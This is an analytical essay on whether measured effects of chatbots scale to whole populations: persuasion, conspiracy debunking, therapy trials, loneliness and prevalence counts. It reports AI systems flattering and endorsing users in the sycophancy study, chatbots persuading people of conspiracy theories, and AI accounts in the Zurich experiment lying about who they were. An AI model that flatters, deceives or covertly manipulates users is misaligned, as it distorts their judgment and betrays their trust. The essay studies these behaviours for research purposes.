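The company that runs a popular chatbot is closest to having both, because people already come to it. Chen and colleagues estimated that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. To persuade its own users, the company would not have to pay $2 or $3 to recruit each one, so the cost model barely applies to it. It would be limited by how often political subjects come up. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot instructed to bring up basic income found an opening in about one conversation in thirty.

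## Do claims about AI's harms and benefits to users scale up?

People rarely discuss politics with chatbots, which limits political persuasion. This limit seems not to apply to claims about AI's effect on wellbeing and beliefs, because many people ask chatbots about their health, their relationships or something they have read. Some of these claims are hopeful, such as that AI could talk millions of people out of conspiracy theories or treat their depression. Others are alarming, such as that AI makes people lonely, dependent or sure they are always right.

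Forecasters reach both kinds of claim by multiplying an effect per person by the number of people exposed, but the weak point in the calculation differs. Few people who believe a conspiracy theory look for someone to argue with them, so low exposure limits the claim about debunking. People already go to chatbots for advice and company, and the difficulty there is knowing what they would have done otherwise.

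### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average. The Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the effect lasted at least two months and that fact-checkers found 99% of a sample of the AI's claims to be true. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025), a reanalysis of the experiment, notes that participants also became less confident in other conspiracy theories.

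The 20% is the average drop in belief, not the share of people who stopped believing. Someone who started at 80 on a 100-point scale and dropped by the average amount would end at 64, still more convinced than not.

Later experiments point the same way. Velez and colleagues cite a November 2026 estimate from the AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review of randomized trials by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD. That is larger than the 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation about basic income, and about 13 times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. Nine trials are too few for a good test of publication bias, but the 2024 experiment alone was large enough that its result is unlikely to be due to chance.

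These results come from people whom researchers recruited and guided into the conversation. After the experiment, the researchers opened a public version of the chatbot, and Dollman reports that it drew more than 30,000 visitors. Even if every visitor was American, that is about one American adult in 9,000. Some visitors were probably curious people with no conspiracy theory to discuss, and committed believers have little reason to visit a site meant to prove them wrong.

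The ADL, an American organization that fights antisemitism, tested short AI conversations on antisemitic conspiracy theories. In its initial sample, the most common number of these theories endorsed was zero, and 23% of people endorsed three or more. A program that paid for such conversations with a cross-section of the public would spend most of its money on people with little or nothing to correct, which would raise the cost per changed mind.

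Ordinary chatbots may be a better way to reach believers, because many people already use them to check claims. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked, asks a chatbot about it and gets a patient, accurate answer has received a weak version of the experiment's treatment. But the chatbot in the experiment was instructed to persuade, was told in advance what the person believed, and had the person's attention for the whole conversation. An answer to a passing question may have a much smaller effect, as the covert persuasion experiment found for basic income.

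Chatbots can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for the theory in some conversations and against it in others, and it could raise belief as well as lower it. A forecaster who multiplies the debunking effect by millions of users should be prepared to multiply the opposite effect too. The net result would depend on how chatbots respond when users raise such theories in everyday use, which these experiments can't measure because the researchers told the model which side to argue.

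### Therapy compared with a waiting list

Exposure is less of a problem for therapy, since people with depression or anxiety often want help. The best-known evidence is a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment. According to Tappin, all participants had clinical-level symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, as measured by a questionnaire. Over four weeks, symptoms of all three conditions improved significantly more among people who used Therabot than in the control group.

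The control group was on a waiting list, so its members received no treatment but knew they would get Therabot later. Some research suggests that being on a waiting list makes symptoms worse, perhaps because it is stressful to know that help exists but you can't have it yet. If that happened in this trial, part of the measured benefit came from harm to the control group. Suppose symptoms fall by 5 points with the chatbot, fall by 1 point with no treatment, and rise by 1 point on a waiting list. The measured benefit would be 6 points, but the benefit over no treatment would be 4. If a support group would have lowered symptoms by 4 points, the chatbot's advantage over it would be 1 point.

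The university's press release and much of the news coverage suggested that Therabot rivaled human therapists, but no group in the trial saw one. Tappin points out that therapists are in short supply, so some patients may otherwise wait months for treatment. For them, a waiting list is the right comparison. The result can't be applied to everyone with depression, and it applies even less to people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot not adapted for treatment.

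Trials of AI-delivered help under everyday conditions still seem scarce, though more are coming. Wani (2026), in *AI RCTs Are Booming*, reports that randomized trials of AI are increasing, but warns that a technology that changes quickly and spreads widely is hard to randomize. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) lists planned or ongoing studies, including one titled "Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?" and a test of an AI math tutor in Sierra Leone.

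AI medical devices can come into use before anyone tests whether they improve patients' health, even where a regulator is involved. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, traced every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been tested for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. A forecaster who estimates a device's health benefit by multiplying its accuracy by the number of patients is therefore usually guessing. Most of these devices are not conversational, so the count is only weak evidence about whether chatbots help.

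### What the flattery study compared

The best-known alarming result concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported that 11 AI models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than humans did.

That 49% appears to be an average of gaps in percentage points, although most readers would take it as a relative increase. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher, or about 87%. A relative increase of 48% would give only 58%. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The human endorsement rate was therefore zero by design,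 so the models' rate of 51% can't be expressed as a relative increase.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. In all three, people who received the flattering version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends:

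| Experiment | Change in belief that one was right (points on a seven-point scale) | Change in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first version | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, second version | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, as in much of the persuasion research. People probably hold firmer views about a quarrel they lived through than about a stranger's, and an eight-round conversation is less uniform than a fixed text. The live experiment also measured only what people said they intended to do, not whether they later apologized.

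Each figure in the table is the difference between two specially instructed versions of GPT-4o. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The researchers checked that the flattering version endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, so it is a fair stand-in for a real product, but hardly anybody uses a chatbot with the other set of instructions.

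Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version to compare with, and say that participants often took neutral replies as mild approval. Without one, it isn't possible to tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them humbler. In the live experiment, people rated how right they were at about 5.2 after flattery and 4.2 after criticism. The effect of the flattering chatbot depends on what the rating would have been without it:

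| Rating the person would otherwise have given | Effect of the flattering chatbot |
|---|---|
| 4.2, as after talking to the critical chatbot | +1.0 |
| 4.7, for example after thinking it over alone | +0.5 |
| 5.2, for example after talking to a supportive friend | 0 |
| 5.5, for example after talking to a friend who dislikes the other person | −0.3 |

Only the first row comes from the experiment, and the rest are invented. Tappin argues that friends, spouses and colleagues might well be more flattering than the critical chatbot, and perhaps even than the flattering one. We can't settle this from the 49% comparison, because the humans in it were advice columnists and strangers on Reddit, whom people seldom consult about a quarrel.

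The experiments were designed to test whether a company would change users' judgment by making its chatbot less flattering, and they do provide good evidence on that question. A developer choosing between two versions of a product faces this same comparison. But the less flattering version would be milder than a chatbot that condemns the user, so the change would probably be smaller than in the table.

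### Why people may go back for more flattery

Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones, and said they were about 13% more likely to return to the flattering source with similar questions. In the covert persuasion experiment, by contrast, users who received slanted answers were less willing to continue with the chatbot. A company may therefore lose some of its audience by pushing a political view, but gain users if its chatbot flatters them. If flattery does attract more use, exposure to it would rise along with its effect, and a forecast that holds the number of conversations constant would be too low.

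Exposure already looks substantial. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious, and nearly half of adults under 30 said they had asked AI for relationship advice. The second figure comes from *Singles in America*, a survey by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute, so it may not describe married people. Neither survey shows how often these conversations concern a quarrel. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that they screened out 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited for the live experiment, because participants needed to have had a conflict very similar to one of four examples. The effect was measured only in people with such a conflict in mind, so it would be wrong to apply it to every user who asks for advice.

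### How the comparison can reverse the sign

In the loneliness experiment described at the start, talking with a chatbot helped about as much as talking with a stranger, while YouTube and solitude did not help. Tappin uses this research to show that the choice of comparison can turn a benefit into a harm. For any user:

**net effect of the chatbot = effect of the conversation − effect of whatever it replaced**

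Suppose the conversation lowers loneliness by 1 unit, while YouTube or solitude doesn't change it. The experiment didn't include time with friends, so suppose also that a call to a friend lowers loneliness by 2 units. A person who replaces videos with the chatbot gains 1 unit, and a person who replaces calls to friends loses 1. If 10% of the time people spend with the chatbot would have gone to friends and the rest to videos or solitude, the average benefit is 0.8 units. If 60% would have gone to friends, the average is a loss of 0.2 units. The conversation is the same in both cases, but across 100 million users the total is a large benefit in the first case and a large loss in the second.

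A second experiment in the same set comes closer to the comparison a forecaster needs. Participants reported their loneliness every day for a week, and the researchers assigned some of them to talk with GPT-4 while the others kept to their usual routine. The GPT-4 group was less lonely on most days, but not all. Because the control group continued its usual activities, researchers didn't have to guess what the chatbot replaced. But a person who fits in a 15-minute conversation at a researcher's request may give up something different from what a lonely person gives up to use a chatbot on their own initiative. In a third experiment, talking with GPT-4 reduced loneliness more than keeping a journal did.

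Tappin also notes that in several places the researchers excluded participants based on their answers to questions asked after the treatment. If the conversation affected those answers, the remaining groups were no longer comparable. The findings were consistent across the experiments, but this is only partly reassuring because the same mistake could bias several results in the same direction.

The measured effect of chatbots on what people know also depends on the comparison. In experiments on topics such as crime and vaccine safety, people who asked ChatGPT formed more accurate beliefs than people who looked up nothing, but no more accurate than people who searched the web. Results were mixed when the comparison was information written by scientific organizations, and in one experiment ChatGPT's fact-checks of news headlines worked less well than those designed by human researchers. Most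 of this work used older models without web access. Newer ones may do better, but an estimate of how many people AI has informed should still exclude those who would have learned as much from a search engine.

### A legal test that needs a baseline

This problem now arises in European law. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use "manipulative or deceptive techniques" to cause people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, even if it did not intend to manipulate anyone.

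Whether someone would "otherwise" have decided differently depends on the alternative, and Tappin found no definition of that alternative in the Act or its guidelines. It could be no contact with AI, a different version of the same chatbot, or the advice the person would have received elsewhere. By mid-2026, regulators had not brought a major case that might settle which one applies.

The flattery experiments show how much could depend on the choice of baseline. In an exploratory analysis of the letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, Cheng and colleagues found that about 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Out of 100 people who received flattery, then, 50 did not apologize, and at most 25 of them would have held back after criticism. Since at least half of the 50 would have acted differently with the critical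 chatbot, a court using that baseline could conclude that flattery probably changed any given person's decision. But if 45 in 100 would have held back after talking to a friend, flattery might have changed the decision of as few as 5 of the 50, and a court comparing flattery with a friend's advice would struggle to reach the same conclusion.

A letter about an imaginary quarrel is far from significant harm, so this example only illustrates the reasoning. A real case would be harder because the court would have to judge what one person would have done, while an experiment can only estimate how often people like that person would have acted differently.

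### Counting people in distress

Companies sometimes publish counts of people in a certain state, which can be mistaken for measures of an effect on a population. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

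This figure is a prevalence, the share of a group in which a condition is present. It measures how many people in distress were talking to ChatGPT, not how many were in distress because of it. Any service with 800 million users will include many people thinking about suicide, and the count would double if the number of users doubled, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The figure is also weekly, and some people will appear in it week after week, so multiplying it by 52 doesn't give a yearly total.

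Prevalence limits how many people in this group an effect could reach, but it doesn't show whether the effect is helpful or harmful. Suppose that, without a chatbot, 20% of the 1.2 million would contact a relative, a doctor or a helpline within a week. If conversations with ChatGPT raise that share to 22%, 24,000 more people seek help each week. If people confide in the chatbot instead and the share falls to 18%, 24,000 fewer do. OpenAI's figure would be 0.15% in both cases. Counts of people who turn to a chatbot for emotional support likewise don't show how many it has helped.

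The count is uncertain because the condition is rare. If a system for detecting these conversations wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who showed no such signs, it would flag about 800,000 people, two thirds of the published total. It would also miss people who never mention how they feel. Neither error would matter much for a common condition, but at 0.15% a small change in the definition or the detector can move the total by hundreds of thousands.

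The figure still matters. A company that knows over a million users a week may be planning suicide has strong reasons to make its chatbot respond well to them, whatever the cause of their distress. But anyone who cites the figure as a count of people harmed by the chatbot needs another kind of data.

### Data that would identify the effect

The most direct evidence would come from randomly varying how the chatbot responds. A company could give some users a version that urges people in distress to contact a human sooner, give others the existing version, and compare the outcomes. This would be ethical only if nobody knew which version was better and both met a minimum standard of safety. Companies also change their models without running experiments. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it was too flattering. If such an update reaches users on different dates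 for reasons unrelated to their wellbeing, researchers could compare those who have it with those who don't yet.

Data on outcomes has to come from outside the conversation, because a user who stops writing may have recovered, found help or got worse. Follow-up surveys would provide some of this data, and health records could provide more if users agreed to share them.

Rare outcomes also require very large samples. Detecting a change in help-seeking from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 people in each group for the usual 80% chance of finding a real difference. If a chatbot raised the rate of an outcome from 1% to 1.1%, each group would need about 160,000. Academic researchers can't recruit that many people in distress, so AI companies hold most of the data that could answer the question.

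Comparing versions of a chatbot doesn't measure the effect of having one at all. To measure that, researchers could pay a random group of users to stop using chatbots for several weeks, as in the Facebook experiments. Tappin suggests combining such experiments with time-use diaries and short questions sent to people's phones during the day, which would show what they do instead. Each source has gaps, since records of online activity miss face-to-face conversations and people often misremember how they spent their time.

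Widespread adoption will make these trials harder. If half of the control group uses a chatbot anyway, the difference between the groups shrinks by half, and a trial needs about four times as many participants to detect it. Tappin also observes that once nearly everyone uses a chatbot, the friend you would have called may be busy talking to one. Taking the chatbot away from a few people in an experiment doesn't make their friends more available, so researchers can learn more about AI's effect on loneliness across a whole society from places where adoption is still low.

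## When can a small average effect still matter?

Correcting for selective publication, low exposure and decay often leaves only a fraction of the originally reported effect. But psychologists have argued since the 1980s that even a tiny effect can have large consequences if it repeats or reaches many people, and their standard example comes from baseball.

Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, estimated how much skill differences between major-league players matter in a single turn at bat. A player's batting average is the share of turns that end in a hit. Averages center on about 0.270 with a standard deviation of 0.025, so the variance due to skill is 0.025² = 0.000625. The total variance of a yes-or-no event with a 27% chance is 0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.197. Skill therefore explains about a third of 1% of the variation in whether a batter gets a hit. The median guess among 61 psychologists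 and graduate students at Yale was 25%.

However, a player bats about 550 times in a season, so most of the luck averages out. With Abelson's figures, skill would explain about 64% of the variation in players' season averages. Abelson concluded that researchers should judge a small effect by how far it accumulates in practice, and gave advertising as a possible example.

Baseball suits this argument unusually well because a hit stays on the player's record all season. If hits dropped off the record after a week or two, the way many persuasion effects fade, the average would reflect only recent games and would again depend mostly on luck.

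Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, applied the argument to psychology in general. They measure effects as correlations (r), and an r of .05 is about 0.10 SD. They describe such an effect as very small for a single event but potentially consequential over many. They imagine a political consultant choosing between two television advertisements whose persuasiveness differs by r = .05, for an audience of 30 million. If about half of the viewers would support the candidate anyway, the better advertisement would persuade about 5 percentage points more of the audience, or 1.5 million people. This figure assumes that the difference measured in an experiment carries over in full to viewers at home. Chen and colleagues collected deflators for advertisements from experts, which ranged from 1% to 60%. Applying them reduces the figure to between 15,000 and 900,000.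 The consultant should still pick the better advertisement, but the number of additional people it persuades is very uncertain.

The other common example comes from medicine. Funder and Ozer cite a correlation of only .03 between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack, which meant 85 fewer attacks among 10,845 people. Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow used the same example in 2022 when they called small effects the indispensable foundation of psychology as a cumulative science.

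### The demand for evidence of accumulation

Two groups of psychologists replied that the claim that small effects accumulate is factual and needs evidence. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues counted 48 papers that cited the article by Götz and colleagues. Of these, 31 used the citation to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered arguments against its importance.

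Anvari and colleagues list processes that can enlarge an effect outside the study, such as repetition and spread from person to person, and others that can shrink it. People get used to a repeated stimulus, push back when they feel pressure, or drift back to their usual state. An effect can also depend on circumstances that differ elsewhere. For example, programs to strengthen marriages in the United States were based on research with middle-class couples but offered to poorer couples at eight sites. They helped at one site, made no difference at six and harmed couples at one. Anyone who says an effect will grow should name the process that enlarges it and explain why the opposing ones will be weaker.

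Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, also object to the aspirin example. They compare it to a bulletproof vest, which has a large effect on people who get shot and almost none on average across millions of people who never do. In the same way, aspirin's average looks small because many people who take it would never have had a heart attack. Psychologists usually study people who could all benefit, so a small average in their experiments can't hide a large benefit in this way. (Funder and Ozer describe the aspirin takers as people who had already had a heart attack, a group that the vest comparison fits less well.)

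In persuasion research, a small average effect in a survey experiment means that the message did little, but in a field experiment it could reflect a strong effect on the few people who saw the message. Velez and colleagues checked this for covert persuasion by a chatbot and found that the effect on people exposed to it was only twice the average for the whole group.

### A small effect measured at full scale

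Researchers can sometimes avoid extrapolation by running the experiment on a whole population. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, did this on Facebook during the 2010 US congressional elections. Some users saw a reminder to vote, some saw the same reminder with photos of friends who had already voted, and a control group saw neither. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How a Facebook Experiment Increased Real-World Election Turnout*, the plain reminder had no effect, while the one with friends' photos raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points.

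Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and compared the results:

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout | 0.39 pp | 0.24 pp |
| Extra votes by people who saw the message | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Extra votes by their close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |
| Total | 340,000 | 270,000 |

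For the 2012 headcount, the researchers found exact matches in public voting records for about 14.5 million people assigned the full treatment. Multiplying that number by 0.24 percentage points gives about 35,000 votes. The records came from 13 states with about 40% of registered voters, so the researchers divided by 0.40 to get a national estimate of roughly 90,000. This calculation is unusually cautious because it assumes that the message had no effect on users whose records they couldn't match, a much larger group than those they matched.

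The effect is less certain than it looks in the table. Because Facebook wanted most users to have the same experience on Election Day, only 1% of users were in the group that saw nothing. Turnout was 73.91% in that group and 74.08% among people assigned the full treatment, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, and the confidence interval then ran from 0.03 to 0.44 points. By the same arithmetic, that is 11,000 to 160,000 direct votes.

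The effect through friends is larger but harder to verify. Jones and colleagues estimated that each close friend assigned to see the banner raised a person's own chance of voting by 0.10 percentage points. People had about five close friends on average, so the total is 0.50 points, twice the effect of seeing the message oneself. This is hard to check because 98% of users were assigned the banner. By my calculation, only about one in ten people with five close friends had any close friend who wasn't assigned it.

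The estimate comes mostly from comparing people whose friends were all in the banner group with people who had one friend outside it, then multiplying the difference by five. If one friend's example is enough for most people, the fifth friend adds little and the estimate is too low. If people respond only when nearly everyone around them seems to be voting, the estimate is too high.

Unlike most persuasion, a message on Election Day asks people to do something most of them already approve of, and they act on it within hours, so it has little time to fade. The extra voters came from both parties. If they had split 52 to 48, the 270,000 votes would have given one side a net gain of about 11,000 nationwide. A platform that showed the reminder only to one party's supporters could give that party nearly all the extra votes.

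### Personality-targeted advertisements

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) reports similarly ambitious field experiments with a weaker design. Sandra Matz and colleagues showed advertisements to more than 3.5 million people and matched the wording to personality traits, which researchers can infer from the pages people like on Facebook. Advertisements that fitted a person's extraversion or openness to experience drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ones that didn't.

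Those are relative increases, and few people who see an online advertisement buy anything. If one viewer in 10,000 buys after seeing a mismatched advertisement, a 50% increase means 50 extra purchases per million viewers.

The design also leaves doubt about the cause. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in a letter to the journal, *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, that Facebook's software decides who sees each advertisement. *The A-B Test Deception* describes how platforms deliver each advertisement to the mix of users they expect to respond best. If a company shows two versions to the same audience of extraverts, one version may reach keen shoppers and the other people who rarely buy online, so a difference in sales could come from who saw each version instead of the wording. A later study, *Ad-based social media interventions increase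 belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, found signs that Meta's system had not distributed the study's advertisements at random.

Matz and colleagues agreed in their *Reply to Eckles et al* that such software can distort field studies, but argued that it was unlikely to explain their pattern of results. The turnout experiment avoids the problem because the researchers randomly assigned the message to individuals and checked public records of who had voted. Tailoring also added little in the chatbot experiments.

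### Conditions in which small shifts add up

The simplest case is a close election, where a small effect can change the winner. In Florida in 2000, 269 people changing sides would have reversed the result. But close elections are rare. Suppose the margins in 400 two-candidate races are spread evenly, from a 40-point win for one party to a 40-point win for the other. If a message persuades one voter in a thousand to change sides, every margin moves by 0.2 points in the same direction and the winner changes in about one race. Campaigns can concentrate on the races that look close, but their opponents do the same.

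Small effects add up with repetition if they last. Anvari and colleagues give the example of mass-media campaigns against smoking, whose effects look small by conventional standards but are considered important because so many people quit. Someone who quits may need no further persuasion. Opinions are less stable, and there is only weak evidence that the effects of repeated messages build on each other, both for partisan news and for the covert chatbot, whose effect did not clearly grow over eight weeks.

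A small effect can also matter more if it comes from a single source. If 1,000 human advisers each shifted their clients' views by about 1 percentage point, some to the left and some to the right at random, the average shift across all clients would typically be about 0.03 points. If all the clients instead consulted the same chatbot and it leaned by 1 point, the average shift would be the full point because no opposing shifts would cancel it. The nearest evidence of such a common influence is X's algorithmic feed, which moved users toward conservative positions on several issues. Researchers have yet to show that a chatbot's ordinary answers have a similar effect.

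The Facebook experiments suggest that effects can spread from person to person, but the spread depended on the format. Friends of people who saw the banner voted more often, while news feed stories about voting had no detectable effect on the friends of people who saw them. Copying a friend's vote is also easier than retelling a chatbot's argument about tariffs convincingly, and the persuasion experiments did not measure effects on participants' friends.

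The number of people persuaded can be a poor measure of impact when a few of them have power. Abelson mentions repeated decisions by like-minded policymakers as another process through which small effects may accumulate, and a chatbot that slightly changed how legislators or judges weighed a case could affect millions of people who never used it. The chatbot experiments recruited ordinary adults, so they don't show whether this would happen. A minister with settled views, staff and lobbyists may be harder to persuade, or may rely on a chatbot's summary because time is short.

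Finally, an average can hide large effects on a minority. Funder and Ozer cite the statistician Andrew Gelman's observation about a program that teaches students that they can develop their abilities. An average gain of 0.1 grade points could mean a full point for a tenth of the students and nothing for the rest. A large trial of such a program found a larger effect among at-risk students in lower-performing schools than in the whole sample.

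The covert chatbot's effect of 0.05 points on a five-point scale could likewise mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in 80 moved from one end of the scale to the other. In a group of 1,422 people, that would be about 18 individuals, too few for the experiment to detect. Coppock and colleagues looked for such differences between groups of voters in their responses to political advertising and found little. Large effects on a few people are more worrying for emotional harm, because slight benefits to everyone else don't make up for serious harm to a few users.

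### What works against accumulation

Rival persuasion can cancel an effect, but only if both sides reach the same people with similar force. In practice one side may have far more money, or a single company may control the channel.

Noticing a bias does not reliably protect people from it. In Velez and colleagues' study, users recognized open persuasion far more easily than covert persuasion, yet the open conversation changed their opinions much more. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a pilot study of 565 people in which a pop-up warning did not significantly reduce the persuasiveness of political advertisements matched to personality. Wariness probably limits influence mainly by driving people away, which can happen only if they have an alternative.

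Lack of interest is harder for a persuader to overcome. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect most people to keep consuming little political news even if AI use becomes widespread. According to Anthropic's figures, interest in elections rises as a vote approaches, but from a very low level.

### The dispute in 2026

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues released *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint on their contest between AI and human persuaders, and saw significant implications for political communication. In *Import AI 462* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results definitive and noted that humans could match the AI only under artificial constraints. The limits on the AI's speed and message length were artificial, but the experiment also gave every persuader an artificial advantage by paying people to listen.

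The skeptics accept the experimental results. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading someone is easier than getting their attention and then shifting a view they already hold. The same difficulties would limit good uses, such as helping people quit smoking. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan and colleagues expect AI to reinforce existing habits more than it transforms them, and doubt that it will durably change opinion at scale. They do see other risks, because AI makes monitoring and producing content easier for groups with few resources, and governments that control its development could build their preferred narratives into it.

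In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) concludes that the persuasion found in studies does not carry over to the real world. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used a chatbot to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

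This is good evidence against very large effects, but it can't rule out small ones. Polls miss by several points for many reasons, so a half-point shift toward Republicans would have gone unnoticed, and nobody knows how they would have done without the advertisements. Also, most of the money went to videos made with AI's help, while the experiments tested conversations. The text campaign is closer to the experiments. Going by its figures, two or three in every thousand targeted voters had a long exchange. This supports Simon's point about attention but doesn't show how far those voters moved.

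Forethought, a research organization, takes a position in between. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) judges that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is between that of a median person and a median professional. The definition includes building relationships, holding attention and deceiving people, which short experiments barely test. With moderate uncertainty, Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible influence in the world than to the experiments.

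But Linch also argues that experiments might understate what models can do, because university researchers usually have to be honest with participants and malicious users don't. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, the model placed at about the 78th percentile of human writers. In the covert Zurich experiment on the real forum, where some of the AI accounts lied about who they were and one claimed to be a trauma counselor, the accounts reached the 98th percentile. The two percentiles aren't directly comparable, since the first is based on ratings and the second on changed minds.

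Others expect the gap between experiments and ordinary life to narrow as models improve and people use them more. Tadepalli quotes Sam Altman's 2023 prediction that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence, and an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk expected many people to fall for extremely persuasive systems. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, the marketing scholar Jake Teeny says that online content fully tailored to one person doesn't exist yet but is becoming more realistic. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes how chatbots could gain influence without any attempt to win an argument. People who treat a chatbot as an assistant, colleague or partner may come to trust it and defer to it, and a company could sell advertisers influence over the chatbot's answers. The review also says that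 AI might add almost nothing to what advertisers and campaigns can already do.

Better models alone would probably not close the gap, because the leading ones already differ little in persuasiveness and people's attention remains scarce. Growing trust could change more, since users who rely on a chatbot bring their questions to it without being recruited. Velez and colleagues found that users who trusted their chatbot more were also persuaded more, but that difference could be due to chance. Eight weeks of persuasion also can't show what several years of reliance would do.

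## How should a population-scale forecast be built?

Campaigns, regulators and AI companies have to plan before researchers settle how much chatbots persuade people in everyday life. To give them a usable estimate, a forecaster should adjust the experimental result toward the effects found for similar interventions, carry the uncertainty in every factor through the multiplication, and check the total against a field experiment.

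### Pulling the estimate toward the record

A small trial's result is partly luck, and lucky results attract the most attention. A forecaster who knows how similar interventions have performed can correct for this by averaging the new result with the record, a method that statisticians call shrinkage. The average is precision-weighted, which means that each figure gets a weight of 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty:

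**combined estimate = (x/s² + m/t²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/t²)**

Here x is the trial's estimate, s is its standard error, m is the average effect in past trials, and t is the standard deviation of true effects around that average.

Suppose a trial of a new reminder letter reports a gain of 8 percentage points with a standard error of 4. Large trials by US nudge units averaged 1.4 points, and suppose the true effects in such trials have a standard deviation of 2. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives the new trial a weight of 1/16 and the earlier average a weight of 1/4. The combined estimate is (8/16 + 1.4/4) ÷ (1/16 + 1/4) ≈ 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.8, so the true effect could plausibly lie between slightly below zero and about 6 points. For a mailing to a million people, the forecast falls from 80,000 extra responses to 27,000.

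The spread of 2 points is only an illustration, and the answer depends on it. The table shows what happens to the same trial under other assumptions, most of which come from the 2020 working paper by DellaVigna and Linos:

| Assumption about past trials | Combined estimate (pp) |
|---|---|
| Average 1.4, spread 2 (illustration) | 2.7 |
| Average 1.4, spread 3.1 (differences between trials) | 3.8 |
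| Average 1.4, spread 3.9 (also counting differences between nudges in the same trial) | 4.6 |
| Two groups of trials, averaging 0.3 and 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Average 8.7 (published trials), spread 2 | 8.6 |

The fourth row is the most realistic because it accounts for most nudge-unit trials having small effects and a minority having larger ones. A result of 8 points raises the chance that the letter belongs to the stronger group from 22% to about 43%. If it does, its effect is probably around 7 points, and if it doesn't, about 0.4. The combined figure of 3.4 is a fair average across many such letters, but few individual letters would have an effect close to it. A government should probably run a second trial before writing to everyone.

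The last row shows why the record has to include failures, since shrinking toward published trials alone raises the estimate slightly.

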